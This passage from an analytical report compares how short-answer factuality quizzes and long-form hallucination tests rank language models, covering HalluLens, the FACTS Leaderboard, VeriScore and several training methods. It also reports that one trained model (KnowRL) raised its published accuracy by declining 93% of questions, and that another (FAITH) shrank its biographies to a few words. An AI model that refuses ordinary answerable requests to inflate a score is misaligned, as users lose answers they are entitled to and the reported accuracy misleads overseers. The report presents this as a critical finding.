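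R1 averaged fewer supported claims per response than V3, 27.0 against 30.7. In biographies, dividing the average number of supported claims by factual precision suggests that both models made about 60 claims, so R1's lower precision there can't come simply from making more claims. That explanation better fits QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from another developer, which was less precise than its non-reasoning counterpart but gave more supported claims, 27.3 against 21.9.

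The DeepSeek comparison makes it less likely that the o3 result is an artifact of OpenAI's grader, since a different team tested different models with a different checker. It doesn't confirm the size of the difference. VeriScore penalizes a model for every claim that its search results don't support, which was about 60% of the claims in V3's biographies, so its rates aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's.

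Reasoning alone doesn't explain these reversals, because gpt-5-thinking also reasons before it answers and has one of the two lowest error rates in biographies. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards correct mathematics and code, with little attention to facts. To test whether reasoning could help, they trained a small Llama model to reason, rewarding it for factual precision and for relevant, useful answers. Its average precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the number of supported claims per response rose by 23%. A reasoning model can therefore learn to write more accurate long answers, but the experiment doesn't establish what went wrong with o3.

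Results on shorter questions also depend on training. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, another factual quiz. The reasoning models did better than their counterparts if developers had first trained them on examples of reasoning and then rewarded correct answers, but worse if they had received only one of these kinds of training.

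More reasoning doesn't necessarily mean more errors. In *PhantomBench* (2026), a test of what models do at the limits of their knowledge, reasoning models hallucinated more than non-reasoning ones, but OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at a medium reasoning level than at a low one.

### What changes when the models can search

OpenAI repeated the long-form tests with web search for five of the seven models. It left out gpt-5-main and GPT-4o, so the results don't show whether GPT-4o would still beat o3.

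| Model | FActScore prompts, no search | FActScore prompts, with search | LongFact objects, with search | LongFact concepts, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 7.8% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% | 4.1% | 3.1% |

With search, o3's error rate in biographies falls from 24.2% to 5.7%, and o4-mini's falls from 37.7% to 5.1%. The gap between the best and worst models shrinks from 34 percentage points to less than five. Many of the errors must therefore have involved facts that the models could look up but not reliably recall. A closed-book quiz measures recall of facts, which matters less once the model can search.

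SimpleQA accuracy did not predict the order of these five models on the biography test, either without search (rho = 0.05) or with it (rho = −0.05). Biography results without search predicted the order with search much better (rho = 0.89), with only o3 and o4-mini changing places. Five models are too few for firm conclusions, but these results suggest that testing long answers directly, even without search, is better than relying on short-answer accuracy.

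o3 and gpt-5-thinking have almost the same SimpleQA accuracy, but o3's error rate in biographies is 6.5 times gpt-5-thinking's without search and 5.7 times with it. Some of the difference that remains with search probably comes from how carefully each model uses the search results and how readily it adds claims it hasn't checked. SimpleQA without search can't measure how a model uses search results, and its single-answer questions leave little room for unchecked claims.

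ChatGPT has web search on by default, but OpenAI notes that many requests through its API, which lets developers build its models into their own software, don't use search. For those requests, the higher error rates without search are more relevant.

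## Two wider comparisons: HalluLens and the FACTS Leaderboard

The results for OpenAI's seven models may not hold for models from other companies. Two other sets of scores cover more developers. HalluLens, published in April 2025, tests 13 models from six developers on short questions and long answers, both closed-book. The FACTS Leaderboard, published in December 2025, tests 15 newer models from four developers, but its long answers draw on a document supplied with the question.

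The models in HalluLens date from 2024. Their scores are useful for testing whether short-answer accuracy predicts factual errors in long text, but not for choosing a model today.

### How HalluLens tests both formats

Both HalluLens tasks use a collection of 44,754 good-quality Wikipedia pages. Bang and colleagues assume that most advanced models were trained on Wikipedia, so the answers should have been in their training data. They sort the pages into ten difficulty levels by harmonic centrality, a measure of how closely other pages link to a page, which they use as a rough guide to how often the page's content appears in training data.

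For the short task, HalluLens draws 500 pages from each level, and a language model writes one question per page, for 5,000 in total. Each question, such as "Who played flute on 'Living in the Material World'?", must be answerable in a word or a short phrase. The team checked a sample of the reference answers and found 97.2% correct. Unlike SimpleQA, HalluLens did not select questions that particular models had got wrong, so the test isn't biased against one developer's models.

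Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, grades the responses. It first identifies those that decline to answer, then grades the rest as correct, incorrect or unverifiable. Incorrect and unverifiable answers both count as wrong. HalluLens reports that the model is about 97% accurate at identifying abstentions and 96% accurate at judging correctness.

The long task has 250 prompts that need at least a paragraph, such as one asking for the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters extracts the checkable claims from each answer using VeriScore's instructions, then compares each claim with five Wikipedia passages. HalluLens avoids web search because it defines hallucination relative to the model's training data.

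The long prompts, unlike the quiz, use only pages from the five easier levels, because models would decline too many prompts about obscure subjects. This difference may make the two rankings agree less. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet made more errors on obscure quiz questions, while Llama 3.1 405B's error rate stayed fairly steady. Removing the obscure pages from the quiz would probably lower GPT-4o's and Sonnet's error rates on the questions they attempt, relative to Llama's, which could move both models closer to their higher ranks on long-form precision.

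### The HalluLens results

The table lists the models by short-form accuracy. The error shares follow from the published accuracy and refusal rates.

| Model | Short-form accuracy | Short-form error share | Error rate when attempting | Long-form precision | F1@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.6% | 43.3% | 45.2% | 71.0% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.8% | 40.2% | 50.2% | 52.4% | 60.0% |
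| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.6% | 11.6% | 26.8% | 56.9% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.1% | 17.9% | 37.3% | 53.7% | 56.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.6% | 55.2% | 68.3% | 51.6% | 56.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 24.2% | 74.7% | 75.5% | 38.1% | 47.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 19.0% | 24.4% | 56.2% | 57.0% | 58.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.5% | 58.6% | 76.0% | 48.6% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 18.4% | 65.6% | 78.1% | 52.8% | 60.1% |
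| Claude 3 Haiku | 17.7% | 18.7% | 51.3% | 65.2% | 58.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 17.3% | 74.9% | 81.2% | 39.5% | 46.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.7% | 73.4% | 85.2% | 44.5% | 53.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7% | 8.2% | 48.4% | 45.4% | 51.0% |

HalluLens reports much higher long-form error rates than OpenAI does. GPT-4o's claim-level error rate is 29% in HalluLens and 5.6% in OpenAI's biography test, partly because HalluLens counts a claim as an error whenever the five Wikipedia passages don't support it. The two studies' model rankings can be compared, but not their error rates.

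Spearman's rho, calculated from the unrounded percentages, is positive for every combination of scores, so models with better quiz scores tend to do better on long answers.

| Quiz score used for the ranking | Rho with long-form precision | Rho with F1@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Error share | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Error rate when attempting | 0.62 | 0.49 |

This is stronger evidence than the OpenAI scores that short-answer accuracy predicts precision in long text. GPT-4o ranks first on both measures, and the three models with the lowest accuracy rank 10th to 12th on precision. In 52 of the 78 pairs of models, or two-thirds, the model with higher accuracy also has higher precision.

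With 13 models, rho must reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant. The rho of 0.49 for accuracy and precision is not significant, with an approximate 95% interval of −0.08 to 0.82, while the correlations for both error scores are barely significant. The models are also not independent, since they include four Llamas and two each from the Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Claude families.

Much of the agreement between accuracy and precision comes from the two ends of the ranking. Among the nine models that rank 2nd to 10th on accuracy, rho is −0.18. Five models have accuracy between 17% and 19%, and their precision ranges from 39% to 65%. Removing GPT-4o alone lowers the overall rho from 0.49 to 0.35.

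The effect is also modest. In a straight-line fit to all 13 models, precision rises by about 4.5 points for every ten points of quiz accuracy. Without GPT-4o, it rises by 2.3 points.

### Mistral Nemo and Claude 3 Haiku

Mistral Nemo and Claude 3 Haiku account for more than half of the disagreement between the accuracy and precision rankings, measured by squared differences in rank. Nemo is 6th on accuracy and last on precision, while Haiku is 10th on accuracy and 2nd on precision. Choosing Nemo over Haiku for its higher accuracy would mean a claim-level error rate of 62% instead of 35%.

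Haiku declined 64% of the quiz questions, compared with 1% for Nemo, which partly explains Haiku's low accuracy. In long text, Nemo appears to make nearly twice as many claims per response as Haiku, but only a couple more supported ones. Multiplying recall by 32 gives roughly 19 supported claims per response for Haiku and 21 for Nemo. Dividing those counts by precision gives about 29 claims in total for Haiku and 56 for Nemo. These estimates are rough because recall is capped and the published scores are averages.

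Haiku is only 5th on F1@32 because its recall is the second lowest of the 13 models. Quiz accuracy probably matches F1@32 better than it matches precision because quiz accuracy and F1@32 both rise when a model supplies more correct facts. A model can score well on both and still make many false claims. The 0.49 for precision is therefore more relevant than the 0.60 for F1@32 to how often a long answer is wrong.

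Some of the smaller reversals are not meaningful. Six models have precision between 51.6% and 57.0%. If a model's precision varies between responses with a standard deviation of 25 points (an invented but plausible figure), its average over 250 responses has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Noise of that size could make many of the six swap places on new prompts, but it could not explain Haiku's 27-point lead over Nemo.

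### How the FACTS Leaderboard works

Google DeepMind (2025) announced the FACTS Leaderboard on 9 December with scores for 15 leading models. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes its four tests, whose average is the headline score. The two tests closest to the formats compared here are Parametric, a closed-book quiz, and Grounding, which requires long answers based on a supplied document.

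Parametric has 2,104 questions on subjects that many users ask about, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. To keep the quiz hard, the team chose the less common of these subjects and dropped every question answered correctly by any of five open-weight models, which anyone can download. With these models as the filter, the team did not select questions based on the failures of any of the 15 tested models. Three people then checked each question and answer, and every answer had to appear in Wikipedia.

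Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that is on the leaderboard, grades each answer three times. It also produced the draft answers, using search. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro rank first and second on the quiz. The team reports the same ranking when OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 shared the grading, so favoritism seems less likely.

In Grounding, each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, or very roughly 24,000 words, and a request to summarise it, rewrite it or answer a question about it. The documents cover fields such as finance, medicine and law. The model must use only the document. Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, decide whether the document supports every claim in the answer that needs support. An answer fails if it contains even one unsupported claim or if it avoids the request, for example by summarising a report on wind energy with the remark that wind energy is "good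 because it is renewable" but has "some challenges too".

This differs from factual precision, because a longer answer has more chances to fail. Suppose the document supports 98% of a model's claims and errors occur independently. An answer with 10 claims would pass 82% of the time, and one with 40 claims would pass 45%.

The judges are also unreliable on individual answers. Human raters found 68 ungrounded answers in a test set of 320. The published precision and recall imply that the raters agreed with GPT-5 on 46 of the 115 answers it flagged as ungrounded, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 33 of the 75 it flagged. False alarms would lower all scores without changing the order much if they were equally common for every model, but they could change the order if some styles of writing trigger more of them.

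### The FACTS results

| Model | Closed-book accuracy | Rank | Grounding score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1 | 69.0% | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 2 | 74.2% | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 58.6% | 3 | 54.7% | 10 |
| o3 | 57.1% | 4 | 36.2% | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 5 | 69.6% | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.5% | 6 | 45.6% | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.2% | 7 | 50.0% | 11 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 33.2% | 8 | 54.8% | 9 |
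| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7% | 9 | 69.9% | 2 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 10 | 62.1% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet Thinking | 29.0% | 11 | 61.8% | 6 |
| o4-mini | 20.5% | 12 | 29.3% | 15 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.4% | 13 | 56.1% | 8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 14 | 58.3% | 7 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8% | 15 | 43.1% | 13 |

The rho between the two rankings is 0.28, with an approximate 95% interval of −0.27 to 0.69. In 62 of the 105 pairs of models (59%), the model with higher quiz accuracy also has the higher Grounding score. Rho is slightly higher for two other scores from the same quiz, at 0.34 for the error rate when attempting and 0.42 for the error share. All three values are below the 0.52 cut-off for 15 models.

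o3 falls the most, from 4th on the quiz to 14th on Grounding, and without it the rho for accuracy would be 0.41. GPT-5 scores one point lower than o3 on the quiz but almost twice as high on Grounding. In OpenAI's own results, too, o3 nearly matched gpt-5-thinking on SimpleQA but made far more errors in long answers. GPT-5 mini rises from 14th on the quiz to 7th on Grounding, where it scores higher than Grok 4, which answers almost four times as many quiz questions correctly.

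The two judges are also among the models tested, and both rank high on Grounding, with Gemini 2.5 Flash 2nd and GPT-5 3rd. Rho is still 0.28 when both are left out, so the disagreement with the quiz doesn't seem to come from judges favoring their own answers. The judges also don't favor every model from their own developers, since OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini have the two lowest scores.

### Why Grounding is only indirect evidence

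Grounding tests measure whether a model stays faithful to a document, not whether its memory is accurate. Suppose a company report gives annual revenue but not the year the company was founded. If a model adds the correct year from memory, the answer fails, because the model was told to use only the document. If the report contains a false figure, an answer that repeats it passes. Knowing many facts is therefore not enough for a high score, and may lead a model to add things the document doesn't contain.

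A model that remembers few facts can also do well on Grounding, because the document supplies them. Gemini 2.5 Flash answers only 31% of the quiz questions correctly but has one of the highest Grounding scores. The weak correlation is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't contradict the stronger one in HalluLens, where both tasks depend on memory. The intervals around the two correlations also overlap so widely that the difference could be due to chance.

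The other two FACTS tests help separate the effect of answer length from the effect of where the facts come from. In Search, models give short answers to questions that usually need several steps, and all models use the same web search tool. In Multimodal, models answer questions about images, and their answers are often a paragraph long.

| Pair of FACTS tests | Rho |
|---|---|
| Closed-book quiz and Search | 0.23 |
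| Closed-book quiz and Grounding | 0.28 |
| Search and Grounding | 0.04 |
| Closed-book quiz and Multimodal | 0.54 |
| Multimodal and Grounding | 0.54 |

The closed-book quiz correlates no better with Search, another short-answer test, than with Grounding. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, ranks 2nd on the quiz but 13th on Search. Changing where the facts come from can therefore reorder the models even when the answers stay short, which makes it hard to attribute the low correlation with Grounding to answer length alone.

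Multimodal is closer to a test of long answers from memory, although it also tests whether the model can interpret images. In one question, the model is shown a locomotive and has to say what it is and when it was introduced. It can recognise the locomotive from the picture but has to recall the date. A judge checks separately whether the answer covers the essential facts and whether anything in it contradicts the reference facts, the image or common knowledge.

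The share of answers without a contradiction is the part that measures errors. Its rho is 0.32 with closed-book accuracy and 0.52 with the error rate on attempted questions, the latter at the threshold for significance. Grok 4 again falls, from 3rd on accuracy to 14th on avoiding contradictions, while GPT-5 mini rises from 14th to 1st. Some of these errors come from misreading the image, so the comparison can't isolate errors of memory.

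By March 2026, newer models led the closed-book quiz and Grounding, but the two tests still had different leaders. The Aggregate Digest's newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on the quiz with 78.9% and GPT-5.2 first on Grounding with 76.2%. In December, Gemini 3 Pro had led the quiz and Gemini 2.5 Pro had led Grounding. The leaders can differ under almost any correlation across the rest of the table, so the newsletter's figures don't show whether the relationship between the two tests has changed.

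### HalluLens reused on diffusion models

Guo and Tan (2026), in *Lost in Diffusion*, ran both HalluLens tasks on a new set of models. They compared ordinary language models, which write from left to right, with diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill in words at any position over many steps. They replaced the Llama judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also wrote the questions and extracted the claims. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 84% of a sample of 300 claims.

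Their main comparison covers four base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. An appendix covers seven models with that training. The correlations with short-form accuracy differ greatly between the two groups.

| Models compared | Rho, accuracy and long-form precision | Rho, accuracy and F1@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Four base models | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Seven instruction-tuned models | −0.07 | 0.82 |

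The perfect score for the base models is weak evidence because, with only four models, agreement or disagreement this strong would occur by chance 8% of the time.

In the larger group, one diffusion model, Dream-7B-Instruct, distorts the precision ranking. It ranks 6th of seven on quiz accuracy but first on precision, with 95%, because it wrote almost nothing. Guo and Tan found that it declined nearly all the long prompts or returned empty answers, and that its responses contained 23 claims in total, compared with 13,281 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Dream ranks last on F1@32.

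Leaving out Dream raises the rho between accuracy and precision only to 0.26. The other six models have precision between 33% and 39%, so small differences can reorder them. The rho of 0.82 with F1@32 just passes the 0.79 threshold for seven models, but several of the models are closely related. Dream and Fast-dLLM v2 were both built from Qwen2.5 models, and LLaDA2.0-mini was built from Ling-mini-2.0, which is also in the group. All seven answer fewer than 17% of the quiz questions correctly, so the result may not apply to stronger models.

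Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct appears in both studies, so its scores roughly show how much results can depend on the version of the test. Its quiz accuracy was 12.7% in the original HalluLens results and 10.6% with Guo and Tan's questions and judge. Its long-form precision fell from 44.5% to 39.1%. An equal shift for all models would leave the ranking unchanged, but a drop of 5.4 points for one model alone could have moved it from 3rd to 8th place on precision in the original table.

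In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) also used both HalluLens formats, but with only three older models, too few for a useful ranking. They instead tested 46 ways of measuring a model's uncertainty, to see whether high uncertainty signals an error. The best measures varied substantially with the task and the model, so a measure that works for short answers may need testing again before anyone relies on it for long ones.

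Ul Islam and colleagues asked their 16 models for the same facts in both formats, which none of these comparisons does. This removes the mismatch in subject matter that affects HalluLens. Most models got 30–50% of the facts right in each format, and almost all did better on the short questions. Larger models had only a modest advantage. With scores this close, small differences in how much accuracy each model lost in long answers could change their ranking. The team also told the models to give only the information requested in long answers, which makes the comparison of individual facts cleaner but leaves little room for the extra claims that seem to have hurt Mistral Nemo.

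## Whether long-form tests agree with one another

A short-answer test may correlate weakly with a long-form test because it misses something that matters in long text, or because long-form tests rank models differently from one another, so there is no single ranking to predict. Telling these explanations apart requires scores for the same models on several kinds of long answer.

Disagreement between long-form tests limits how accurately any short-answer quiz can predict their rankings. When two long-form tests rank a pair of models in opposite orders, a quiz that ranks the pair must disagree with one of them. If the tests disagree on 30% of pairs, even the best possible quiz will disagree with them on at least 15% of pairs, averaged across the two tests.

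### Sixteen models on six kinds of prompt

In 2024, Song and colleagues used VeriScore to compare 16 models, from the small Gemma 2B to GPT-4o, on 50 prompts from each of six sets. Two of the sets were LongFact and the biography prompts from FActScore. Another two, ELI5 and AskHistorians, contain questions from Reddit forums for simple explanations and for history. In FreshBooks, the model continues a paragraph from a recent non-fiction book, and ShareGPT consists of conversations that ChatGPT users made public.

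GPT-4o had the highest F1@K on every kind of prompt except ShareGPT, where it tied for fifth. Mistral 7B v0.2 came first on ShareGPT but tenth on average. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between each test and the average of all six ranged from 0.56 for ShareGPT to 0.83 for biographies. These correlations are somewhat inflated because the average includes the test being compared with it. Correlations between pairs of tests, calculated from the published scores, are mostly lower.

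| | LongFact | Biographies | ELI5 | AskHistorians | FreshBooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.65 | – | – | – | – |
| ELI5 | 0.71 | 0.69 | – | – | – |
| AskHistorians | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.82 | – | – |
| FreshBooks | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.57 | – |
| ShareGPT | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.63 |

The two sets of Reddit questions produce the most similar model rankings. The biography and ShareGPT rankings are among the least similar, with 36 of the 120 pairs of models in opposite orders. A short-answer quiz could therefore reach an average tau of at most about 0.70 with these two tests.

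Some of the disagreement is noise. Eleven of the 16 models score between 48.6 and 54.8 on ShareGPT, while biography scores range from 4.6 to 56.7. If ShareGPT responses vary as much as assumed for HalluLens (a standard deviation of 25 points), a 50-prompt average has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is enough to reorder most of those 11 models. ShareGPT might agree better with the other tests if it had more prompts.

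The largest reversals are too big to be noise. OLMo 7B, a small open model, scored 16 points higher than the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on ELI5 but 19 points lower on biographies. Much of this reversal comes from response length. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged under nine sentences per response, so it often fell short of the 21 supported claims needed for full recall on ELI5.

That version of GPT-3.5 Turbo nevertheless had the highest factual precision of all 16 models on both LongFact (90.8%) and biographies (54.1%), but it ranked 13th by F1@K on LongFact.

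### Precision agrees less well than F1@K

Song and colleagues also published precision for each kind of prompt. Ranking the models by precision alone lowers the average tau between two long-form tests from 0.61 to 0.48, which means that two tests put about 74% of model pairs in the same order on average. The lowest tau is 0.27, between LongFact and ShareGPT. The highest is 0.68, between LongFact and biographies and also between the two Reddit sets.

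One reason long-form tests disagree is that a model's advantage can depend on the subject. Claude 3 Sonnet's precision in biographies is twice that of Mistral 7B v0.1, 44.2% against 22.1%. On AskHistorians, Sonnet is slightly behind, with 39.6% against 45.1%. Sonnet's small deficit there could be due to chance, but the loss of its 22-point lead is too large a change to be. A user who wants answers about history would learn little about these two models from their biography scores.

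The same 16 models also answered questions from FreshQA, most of which need only short answers. Some of those answers change quickly, such as those about current events, while others never change. The FreshQA score tests whether shorter answers produce a different ranking, but it is not short-form accuracy because VeriScore checked the claims in these responses too, with K set to 4.

| Score used for the ranking | Average tau between two long-form tests | Average tau between FreshQA and a long-form test |
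|---|---|---|
| F1@K | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Factual precision | 0.48 | 0.45 |

On F1@K, FreshQA's tau with the long-form tests ranges from 0.33 for AskHistorians to 0.62 for LongFact. Its average is lower than the average among the long-form tests, but almost the same as ShareGPT's average of 0.49 with the other five. On precision, FreshQA agrees with the long-form tests about as well as they agree with each other. In these results, the subject of the prompt seems to matter at least as much for agreement between tests as the length of the answer.

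The three Claude 3 models rank highest on FreshQA, while GPT-4o is seventh. Song and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's position partly to brevity. GPT-4o gave 3.4 claims per response, below the target of four, while Claude 3 Haiku added background information and gave 5.5. Some of the disagreement between FreshQA and the long-form tests therefore comes from applying F1@K to questions that need only a short answer.

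In HalluLens, quiz accuracy and long-form precision ranked two-thirds of pairs of models in the same order, not far below the 74% for two long-form tests here. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and HalluLens had five times as many long-form prompts.

### One model trained in five ways

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) applied five published training methods meant to make models more factual to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta. They then gave the original model and the five trained versions the same tests. This comes closer to showing how changing a model's training would affect its long answers, which comparisons between different models can't show.

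The methods differ mainly in what they reward:

- FLAME teaches the model to prefer those of its own answers that have higher factual precision.
- FactAlign labels whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable, based on a fact-checker's results.
- KnowRL rewards correct short answers and gives a smaller reward for declining to answer.
- FactGRPO, the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, rewards supported claims in long answers.
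- FAITH estimates whether the model knows an answer, then rewards it for being correct or for declining as appropriate.

The tests were the first 1,000 SimpleQA questions, all 817 TruthfulQA questions, about 490 biographies and about 250 general requests for facts. The models wrote out their TruthfulQA answers instead of choosing a letter. GPT-4o graded the SimpleQA and TruthfulQA answers, and VeriScore checked the long answers.

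| Version | SimpleQA accuracy | TruthfulQA accuracy | Biography precision | Precision on general prompts | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.4% | 41.6% | 35.1% | 61.8% | 27.6 |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 42.4% | 33.8% | 62.1% | 23.5 |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 43.5% | 34.3% | 59.8% | 27.1 |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 40.3% | 28.1% | 58.2% | 29.8 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 23.1% | 34.2% | 62.4% | 25.4 |
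| FAITH | 4.9% | 17.0% | 37.4% | 10.1% | 0.6 |

KnowRL's scores on both quizzes are within about a point of the original model's, but its biography precision is seven points lower, a statistically significant difference. It makes more claims per biography than the original model, but fewer supported ones (11.3 against 12.0).

FactGRPO shows the opposite pattern, with TruthfulQA accuracy dropping by more than 18 points while long-form precision barely changes. Amatya and colleagues link the drop to output format, since training on long answers also made its quiz answers much longer.

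FAITH has the highest biography precision and the lowest TruthfulQA accuracy. It was trained on short quiz answers, and the average length of its biographies fell from 274 words to 3. Its biographies contain an average of 0.4 supported claims, so we can infer almost nothing from its precision about how reliable a useful biography would be.

A rank correlation across these six versions would not mean much, because most of them are too close together to rank. The individual changes are more informative because they show that training can alter long answers without affecting quiz accuracy, and the reverse. The SimpleQA team left open whether training for short questions also improves long writing. In KnowRL's case, training on short questions improved neither quiz accuracy nor long writing.

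Amatya and colleagues trained each version only once, with small add-on adapters and less training than the original papers used, so their results are weak evidence of how well the methods work at full scale. FactGRPO's team reported an average gain in precision of 23 points. Amatya and colleagues reproduced the team's original setup with about a tenth as much training, and precision rose by only 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general prompts.

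They also tried to reproduce each method's published results in that method's own setup, but could not fully reproduce any of them. FLAME improved factual precision but, contrary to the original claim, made answers less helpful. FactAlign's released model improved on its base, but the version they retrained got worse.

The published accuracy gain for KnowRL can mislead because the score leaves out questions the model declined to answer. On 500 SimpleQA questions, the released model's reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, as the original paper had claimed. But the share of questions declined rose from 10% to 93%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

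### What happens when the scoring changes

VeriScore normally checks claims against web search results. When Amatya and colleagues used the Wikipedia article on each biography's subject instead, precision (the share of claims the source supported) fell by about 20 points for every version that wrote at length. The original model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%.

Changing the evidence source also changed the ranking. FLAME and FactGRPO moved from slightly below the original model to above it, and FactGRPO's lead became statistically significant. KnowRL, the only method with a large decline, stayed significantly below the original model. Whether a method appears to help can therefore depend on whether the evidence comes from Wikipedia or the web.

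VeriScore gives credit for any supported claim, even one that doesn't answer the request. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one FactGRPO version wrote that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do. Statements such as "garden designers consider the climate" counted as supported. For every version except FAITH, 36% to 46% of the biographies contained at least one supported but irrelevant claim.

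Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general prompts for the versions that wrote at length. FactGRPO fell from first place to a tie for fourth on general prompts, and the original model fell from second to fifth on biographies. Many of these versions scored within a few points of each other, so the new order isn't necessarily more accurate.

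Changing K alone can shift F1@K, which runs from 0 to 1, by more than 0.1. Raising K from 5 to 29 lowered the original model's biography score from 0.442 to 0.331. The order of the six versions stayed the same, because five of them write similar amounts and FAITH scores far lower at any K. Rankings are more sensitive to K when models differ more in length. In the VeriScore results, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored below OLMo on LongFact at K = 32, but it would probably have scored higher than OLMo at K = 10, because both models' averages are well above that target.

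How a test scores responses without claims can matter even more. VeriScore gives them a precision of zero, so FAITH scores 10.1% on general prompts. Leaving them out raises its score to 78.1%, compared with 58–62% for the other versions. The averaging method can also change which model scores higher. On FreshQA, GPT-4o has a higher share of supported claims than Claude 3 Haiku when all claims are pooled (74.7% against 72.7%). When precision is calculated for each response and then averaged, Haiku leads by 75.3% to 67.9%.

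Changing the quiz grader had less effect on the ranking. Amatya and colleagues regraded the answers with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. This changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades for a given version. The new grader was more lenient and raised the original model's accuracy from 41.6% to 46.6%. But FactGRPO and FAITH remained far behind, and only FLAME and FactAlign, which were within about a point of each other, swapped places.

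### Which faults are random

Some faults in a long-form test vary randomly from one response to the next and affect all models in much the same way. When Amatya and colleagues ran the scorer twice on the same responses, it extracted the same list of claims both times for fewer than half of them. This noise weakens the measured correlation with a short-answer quiz, but using more prompts reduces the effect.

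Other faults favour particular models, and more prompts don't remove them:

| Choice in the scoring | Models that tend to benefit |
|---|---|
| Using only Wikipedia as evidence | Those whose claims stick to what Wikipedia covers |
| Giving credit for irrelevant claims | Those that pad answers with general facts |
| Setting a high K | Those that write more |
| Leaving out responses without claims | Those that make claims only occasionally |

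These faults can raise a correlation as well as lower it. If a quiz and a long-form test both draw on Wikipedia, a model that recalls Wikipedia especially well may do well on both. The two tests would then agree partly because they share a source, and they might not agree on subjects that Wikipedia covers poorly.

Wrongly rejected claims can belong to either group. Two members of Amatya's team independently judged 300 claims against the evidence VeriScore had used. Where the two gave the same judgment, it matched 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. About a third of these rejected claims did have support, so VeriScore probably underestimates precision.

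As with the false alarms in FACTS Grounding, models keep the same order if the scorer makes this mistake equally often for each of them, but the gaps between their scores shrink. Suppose the evidence supports 80% of model A's claims and 60% of model B's. A scorer that wrongly rejects 30% of supported claims and wrongly accepts 2% of unsupported ones would score them at 56% and 43%. The gap narrows from 20 points to about 14, so noise can more easily reverse their order.

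A scorer that wrongly rejects more of model A's claims than model B's can reverse their ranking by itself. Suppose it rejects half of A's supported claims, perhaps because A writes longer sentences or includes more obscure details. A's score then falls to 40%, below B's. Song and colleagues found that long claims connecting several facts are harder to verify from search snippets, so a model that explains causes may lose more points this way than one that lists dates.

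The audit is too small to show whether VeriScore is more accurate on some of the six versions than on others. It covered 50 claims per version, and the two annotators agreed on an average of about 34. The audit could easily miss even a 15-point difference in accuracy between two versions.

### Why agreement between scorers isn't enough

Despite these concerns, automatic scorers arguably still rank models consistently. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for this. VeriScore needs about 60 model calls and searches to check a typical response. VeriFastScore searches the web for each sentence, then extracts and checks all the claims in a single model call, making it 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore overall.

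In a comparison using 100 prompts, the two scorers' results for single responses had a Pearson correlation of 0.80. This measure compares the scores themselves instead of their ranks. Across models, the correlation was 0.94. The paper reports 12 models but names 11. With 11 models, the approximate 95% interval for the 0.94 correlation is 0.78 to 0.98.

The scorers disagreed much more about individual claims than about model scores. In the setting that produced the 0.80, VeriFastScore gave the same verdict as VeriScore on 66% of VeriScore's claims, gave the opposite verdict on 18%, and missed 15%. Most of these differences must have averaged out in the model scores. This is good evidence that random errors in claim-checking needn't ruin a ranking if there are enough prompts.

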